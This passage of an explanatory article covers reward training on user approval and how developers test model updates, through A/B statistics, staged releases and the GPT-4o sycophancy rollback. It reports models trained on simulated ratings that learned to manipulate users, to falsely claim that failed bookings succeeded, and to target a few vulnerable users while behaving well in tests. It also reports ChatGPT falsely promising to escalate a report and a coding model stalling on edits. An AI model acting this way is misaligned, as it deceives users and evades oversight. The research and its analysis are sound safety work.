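For the same reason, the trend over time is hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued over several months, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any one cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or different users may have started leaving ratings. Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about simple failures, which would make troubling conversations a larger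 share of the feedback even if such conversations were no more common.

The researchers also tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, that was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They created 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The preference model then chose the best reply from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among its choices should have risen with sample size if the model preferred them, but it barely changed.

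So the preference model did not reproduce users' tendency to favor disempowering replies in their thumbs ratings, but it did little to correct it. When a disempowering reply and a better one were both available, it sometimes chose the disempowering one. The prompts were not typical of real use, and the model that graded the replies sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference.

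### Training on simulated thumbs

Ratings from past conversations can't show what a model would learn if a developer trained it on them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model would learn from the ratings of simulated users. In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct held conversations with these users. The same model also produced the users' ratings in three of the four settings, and GPT-4o-mini produced them in the fourth. The researchers then used KTO to train Llama on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated the process with the updated model.

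| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and even advise on carrying it out |
| Help with a booking | A successful booking rather than news of an error | To claim success after the booking tool had failed, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying a cigarette | Conversations in which they took the step and had a good experience | To leave out the drawbacks |
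| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model had safety training and behaved well, apart from some of its advice on risky steps. Yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Preliminary experiments with a variant of expert iteration gave similar results, so the problem was not specific to KTO.

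In the therapy setting, the researchers then limited the harmful feedback to a minority of users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give those users such replies while behaving properly with everyone else. It identified them from background information that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. This behaviour would be easy to miss in testing, because someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with these users.

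Adding safety data to training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation instead. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original. When the models reasoned before answering, their reasoning often justified whatever behaviour had earned a high reward.

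The experiment shows that training can find and exploit harmful feedback through ordinary random sampling. It does not show how many real users give such feedback or whether a model could identify them as easily. Every simulated user could be swayed in this way, except in the test where only a minority could. Williams and colleagues say their setup for advice on risky steps is unrealistic. The booking setting is more convincing, because real users often can't see whether a tool call has failed. In Kongsilp's later simulations, customers also thanked an agent for work it hadn't done, and the agent trained on those failures.

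An 8-billion-parameter language model from 2024 is weak by current standards. Williams and colleagues expected more powerful training methods to make the manipulation more effective, but they did not test this. Meta's much larger model, trained on heart reactions alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, mainly learned to add unnecessary farewells, which is a milder fault. That is reassuring about average behaviour, but a model could mislead 2% of its users without noticeably changing the average.

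### Why approval still deserves weight

Most conversations carry little of the risk that Sharma and colleagues describe. When someone asks for a shorter paragraph or a working spreadsheet formula, their approval usually reflects the quality of the answer. The low ratings for regretted actions suggest that users also mark an answer down when they can see the harm it caused. A developer who ignored approval would lose this information along with the misleading clicks. Using paid annotators instead would not remove the problem, since they too can prefer agreement and miss errors.

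Preferring comfort can be reasonable. Someone whose father has just died may want sympathy rather than a review of how she handled his care. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings could reflect a real human desire to defer. They also argue that an assistant can disempower users by replacing their values with its own, even with good intentions. Researchers' standards for judging advice are also open to dispute. Cheng and colleagues note that their human responses, which came from Reddit users and professional columnists, probably reflect American norms.

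These arguments are strongest when the user knows what she is approving. A traveller who gives a thumbs up to a failed booking would change her verdict if she saw the error, so her approval doesn't show that she prefers failed bookings. The grieving daughter would probably approve of the sympathetic reply even if she knew the assistant had chosen to comfort her. Advice about a quarrel falls between the two, because the user's verdict might change if she heard the other person's account, which the assistant doesn't have.

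### Remedies in the reward

A developer can keep approval in the reward while limiting the damage from misleading clicks. The remedies below address different causes of the problem.

| Remedy | Where it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | The user can't see whether the task succeeded | Many kinds of advice have no outcome that a computer can check |
| Delayed rating | The consequences appear after the conversation | Fewer people respond, and some still hold false beliefs |
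| Cap on the weight of approval | Another measure recognises the better answer | It gives little protection where that measure is blind |
| Minimum quality score | An answer has a serious fault that another judge can detect | Approval still decides between answers above the minimum |

Checking the outcome is the most direct remedy for false claims of success. In the booking experiment, the tool returned an error, so the developer could penalise any reply that then claimed success, whatever the user clicked. The developer would also have to penalise replies that talked the user out of the trip, since these hid the failure without making a false claim. An honest report of the error should receive a higher reward than either, even if it annoys the user.

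Delayed ratings are more useful when the outcome depends on later events in the user's life. The developer could pick answers at random and ask users a week later whether the advice had helped. This would catch some messages that users regretted, but the findings on false beliefs suggest it would miss users who still hold those beliefs. The users most hurt by the advice may also have stopped using the assistant, and events unrelated to the advice would affect the ratings of those who remain.

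A small number of delayed ratings could still show where immediate approval is reliable. Suppose that, after a week, users stand by 95% of their thumbs up for code but only 60% of those for relationship advice. The developer could then give less weight to a thumbs up on relationship advice, without waiting a week to recheck each new one. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly propose using small amounts of extra data to learn which content benefits users. Sharma and colleagues suggest including long-term outcomes in the reward and having assistants check in with users periodically, but they did not test either idea.

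A cap limits how much approval can outweigh other measures. Let $Q$ be a quality score from another judge, $A$ the chance of approval, and $w$ the weight of approval:

$$R = (1-w)\,Q + w\,A$$

Suppose a candid answer has a quality score of 0.80 and a 60% chance of approval, while a flattering one scores 0.60 and has a 75% chance. The flattering answer earns the higher reward only if $w$ exceeds 0.57, so capping $w$ at 0.5 would prevent this. But if the judge barely penalizes the flattery and scores that answer 0.78, it earns the higher reward whenever $w$ exceeds 0.12. Training will tend to produce such answers, much as the models in the simulations learned manipulation that the filter missed.

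A minimum quality score stops user approval from making up for a serious fault. The Meta team has an untested proposal of this kind, which would reward hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is high. In the example, a minimum of 0.70 would exclude the flattering answer if the judge scored it 0.60, but not if the judge scored it 0.78.

The judge therefore has to look for the faults that users tend to reward. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view. A developer could have the judge score advice about conflicts on both. The model might learn to add a token sentence about the other person and still agree with the user, so people would still need to read a sample of the replies.

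## Testing an update before and after release

Changing the reward makes bad updates less likely, but the developer still has to test each one. Before release, she can predict users' verdicts, test for particular behaviours and ask experts to use the model. She can then try the update on a small random group of users, release it more widely in stages, keep some users on the old version for months, and restore the old version for everyone if something goes wrong.

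### Before any user sees the update

The check that needs the fewest resources uses a reward model to predict how users will react. Meta's heart predictor closely tracked the live results of ten earlier chatbots, and Han and colleagues found that the approach also worked for several other signals. They caution that prediction can be much harder for signals that depend little on any particular reply or that take a long time to arrive, such as user retention. Offline prediction therefore works best for the immediate reactions that training already tries to increase.

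Behavioural evaluations test for a particular fault, such as sycophancy. A developer could ask the model to assess the same business plan twice, once for its proud author and once for a sceptical investor, and count how often the assessment changes to suit the reader. Every answer gets a score, so these tests need far less data than tests based on clicks. About 1,300 replies from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise in goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.0% in Meta's milder heart-trained model.

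But counting goodbyes only helps if someone thinks to do it. Han and colleagues identified changes in tone by using a sentiment classifier and reading replies themselves, a method they say doesn't scale and misses subtler changes.

Experts who use the model freely can notice faults that nobody has written a test for, but they are less useful for showing that a fault is rare. If an expert reads 300 randomly chosen conversations and finds nothing wrong, the fault could still affect up to 1% of conversations, or 10,000 a day for an assistant that has a million conversations daily. Experts can find rare faults more efficiently by looking for them, for example by playing a lonely or suspicious user over a long conversation.

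### How many answers an A/B test needs

An A/B test has two randomly chosen groups of users, or arms, one for each version. The developer chooses two probabilities in advance. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The power, often 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For approval rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$, each arm needs about

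$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

answers, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a 10% relative change in a reaction rate of 0.1%, from 0.10% to 0.11%, a developer needs about 1.6 million answers per arm. Detecting a 5% change takes about 6.4 million. By comparison, if users accepted 30% of a coding tool's suggestions, about 3,800 suggestions per arm would be enough to detect a 10% change.

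Han and colleagues had a million prompts per arm and a baseline heart rate of 0.1%. A 9.7% gain therefore means about 1,097 hearts instead of 1,000. Chance alone would typically change the difference between two such counts by about 46, so

$$z = \frac{97}{46} \approx 2.1$$

A $z$ above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, and the researchers report a p-value of 0.034. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.7% to 18.7%, so the true gain could be negligible or almost twice the reported figure. A test of this size would detect a true gain of 10% only 59% of the time. Observed gains below about 9% would not be significant, so if the true gain were 5%, every significant increase would be an overestimate.

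This calculation treats each prompt as an independent trial, although the test assigned users, not prompts, to the three versions. Some people tap hearts often and others never do, so ten replies to one person provide less information than ten replies to different people. If each user sends $m$ prompts and the correlation between reactions from the same user is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

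$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose each user sent ten prompts and the correlation was 0.1, which are assumptions rather than Meta's figures. A user who had given one heart would then have about a 10% chance of giving another to any other reply, a hundred times the average. The variance would grow by a factor of 1.9, and $z$ would fall from 2.1 to 2.1/√1.9, or about 1.5, so the 9.7% gain would no longer be significant. The more strongly trained version's 28% gain would still be significant, with $z$ falling from 5.9 to 4.3.

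A developer should therefore treat each user, rather than each click, as one observation. Under the same assumptions, she would need about 3.1 million answers from 310,000 users per arm to detect a 10% change. She can account for the correlation by calculating how often each user gives a heart and comparing these rates between the two arms. She can also check her method with an A/A test, in which both arms get the same model. If she treated the prompts as independent, about 15% of such tests, rather than 5%, would show a "significant" difference.

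Testing more outcomes creates more false alarms. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) report in *Novelty and Primacy* that Microsoft typically runs more than 1,000 online experiments a month, each with tens and sometimes hundreds of metrics. If an update has no effect on 20 unrelated metrics, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level, so the developer has to choose the deciding metric before she sees the results.

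### Releasing in stages

After an update does well in an A/B test, the developer can release it to 1% of users, then 10%, then half. Releasing it in stages limits the damage from a fault that the test missed. If the fault affects one conversation in 10,000 and the assistant has a million conversations a day, it will affect about one conversation a day at the 1% stage, instead of 100 with a full release. With so few cases, the fault is also harder to notice.

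Developers often check the results every day, which makes chance differences more likely to mislead them. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. That is too high for declaring a success but may be acceptable for pausing a release, because a false alarm only delays the release briefly.

A staged release also depends on complaints reaching the developer. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, the chatbot had encouraged Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. When he realised what had happened and wanted to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT claimed that it would escalate the conversation for internal review, which it could not do. OpenAI's own safety tools had repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages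 to him.

### What users learn over time

In a short test, surprise or confusion can look like approval. Sadeghi and colleagues describe an experiment on Microsoft's msn.com homepage that replaced a button for the Outlook website with one for a mail app. Clicks rose by 28% on the button, 27% on the button next to it, and 4.7% on the whole page. The gain on the button shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe that people kept clicking because they expected the Outlook website to open, then tried the neighbouring button to see if anything worked. Microsoft stopped the experiment midway.

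Other reactions take months to develop. If a search engine shows more advertisements, people may click more at first but gradually learn to ignore them, which Google calls ads blindness. A long A/B test captures this learning but can't easily separate it from the immediate effect of the extra ads. The immediate effect also changes with the season and with other updates, often by more than the effect of learning.

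*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated the immediate effect of a change from the effect of what users learn over time. In the simpler design, Google shows one group of browsers the old version and another group the new version for several months, then shows both groups the same version. Any difference that remains must come from what the users learned earlier.

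This design gives no answer until the months are over. Google therefore added a third group that it draws afresh each day from browsers that have almost always had A, and shows that group B for one day. With made-up numbers, the results on a given day might look like this:

| Group | Version before today | Version today | Ad clicks per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A | A | 10 |
| One-day group | A | B | 13 |
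| Long-term group | B | B | 11 |

The immediate effect of B is 13 − 10 = 3 extra clicks. The two groups that see B today differ only in what they saw before, so the learned effect is 11 − 13 = −2 clicks. The lasting gain is 3 − 2 = 1 click, a third of what a one-day test would measure.

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, and each time users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. They attribute the direction of the change to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to. Better ads made people more willing to click later. The learned effects were so strong on phones that Google cut the number of ads there by about 50% over two years. They report that this benefited both users and the business.

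The evidence comes from Google's own researchers, who had few long studies for fitting their predictive models because each usually took about three months. But the comparisons were randomised, and they give good reason to doubt that a week of clicks predicts a lasting benefit. Similarly, an assistant's cheerful style could get more hearts in its first week and fewer in its third month, once users learn that it praises everything.

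Google's design is harder to use with an assistant that remembers its users. Over three months with B, the user learns about the assistant, but the assistant also stores information about the user. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) shows that the standard design gives biased estimates in such cases, and proposes designs that also vary the personalisation. For ordinary tests, Sadeghi and colleagues propose measuring how the gap between the two original groups changes over time. This method needs no extra group and detects learning with less data, but a seasonal change in the update's effect can look like learning.

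### Keeping a long-term control group

Some platforms withhold all new changes from a small group of users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes how Facebook uses such a holdout group to measure the cumulative effect of the thousands of A/B tests it runs every day. This would be useful for a developer who updates an assistant every few hours. Suppose 30 updates each lower a 0.1% heart rate by 0.3% of its value. Detecting one such change would take about 1.7 billion answers per arm, but detecting their combined effect, a drop of almost 9%, would take about two million. However, people in the holdout group miss improvements. Urgent safety fixes should still go to everyone, even though this makes the comparison less clean.

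A comparison of two versions also can't detect a harm that both cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most (84.4%) said productivity was their most frequent use of AI. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely (p = 0.03) and spent more time socialising than those who stopped for one day. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed (p = 0.02), when both groups were free to use AI, much as in Google's simpler design.

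Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced how lonely they reported feeling, and neither p-value is especially small. If the result holds, the problem would not show up in approval clicks. Many participants who gave up AI asked other people for help instead, and a user who gives a thumbs up to a good answer can't know what talking to another person would have been like.

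### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, passed most of OpenAI's checks, but the company had to withdraw it within days. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had tested the changes separately and found them beneficial, but its early assessment was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback, which can favour agreeable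 answers, probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose, in a made-up example, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.10 below a candid one, while every other signal scores it 0.20 above. If the primary signal has 80% of the total weight, the candid answer wins by 0.04. Adding a new signal that takes 10% of the total weight from the primary signal reduces the lead to 0.01. Adding a second one puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.02. OpenAI could have measured how much each change contributed by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time. Neither of its two public accounts includes such a comparison.

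Before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance and similar problems, but its release process included no specific test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' concerns against the positive results and launched the update.

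A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI's live tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use, so they partly measure what the new reward had trained the model to increase. Adding users would have reduced the random error in these measurements but not this bias.

The New York Times later reported a sharper disagreement inside the company, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises. A version known internally as HH did best in A/B tests because users came back more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to good live results than to its testers' doubts, and the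 return rate also favoured a sycophantic model.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Over the weekend, users complained publicly about the excessive praise. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

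The rollback did not remove every problem. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes a post in which chief executive Sam Altman said that the last "couple" of updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. The Decoder notes that the restored version, from March, also had problems with sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) traces one of the first warning signs to March as well, when Altman and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. A developer therefore needs more than one older version to return to, and should run new tests on those versions too.

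OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, refine its training and system prompts, and let users choose among several personalities. In its second account, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, add a trial phase for volunteers, give hands-on testing more influence, improve its A/B tests, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Most importantly, it committed to blocking a launch over problems with behaviour, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good, but it did not promise to stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

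### What laboratories have reported since

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, according to CBS News' *These people turned to ChatGPT for information*. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports the company's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. OpenAI has worked with mental-health professionals on an evaluation that checks whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help. It reports that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

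Outside tests support some of this progress. Digital Trends cites a study involving researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London, which found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. It also cites Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that found the later GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test in which two other companies' models, Grok and Gemini, encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model were more careful.

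These results describe the models' behavior but not how much weight user feedback now has in training. Meta has been more specific. Han and colleagues write that "friendliness hacks" such as the goodbyes put a hard limit on how far they train towards hearts, and the team behind Meta's chat characters decided not to use thumbs as a direct reward.

Commercial pressure may still favour the faults that the new evaluations are meant to detect. The Decoder reports that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone in October 2025 because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness. That month, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Launch decisions will show whether OpenAI keeps its commitment to block a model that is popular but sycophantic.

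### Signs that call for a halt

Any of the following signs is a good reason to stop widening a release and read the conversations behind the numbers. If the cause is serious or remains unclear, the developer should restore an older version while investigating.

- Experienced testers think that the model's behaviour is off, even though its scores are good, as happened before the GPT-4o launch.
- Approval rises while a separate measure of quality falls. Hearts for Meta's chatbot rose by 28% as its helpfulness score dropped.
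- The model suddenly uses one phrase or avoids one kind of work much more often. Meta's chatbot began saying goodbye too much, and Cursor's Composer asked questions to put off risky edits.
- A gain shrinks day by day, as clicks on the msn.com button did.
- Safety tools repeatedly flag the assistant's messages to the same person, as OpenAI's did with Brooks.
- Users report that the assistant understands them as no person ever has. OpenAI's leaders received such emails in March 2025, the month before the update that they had to withdraw.
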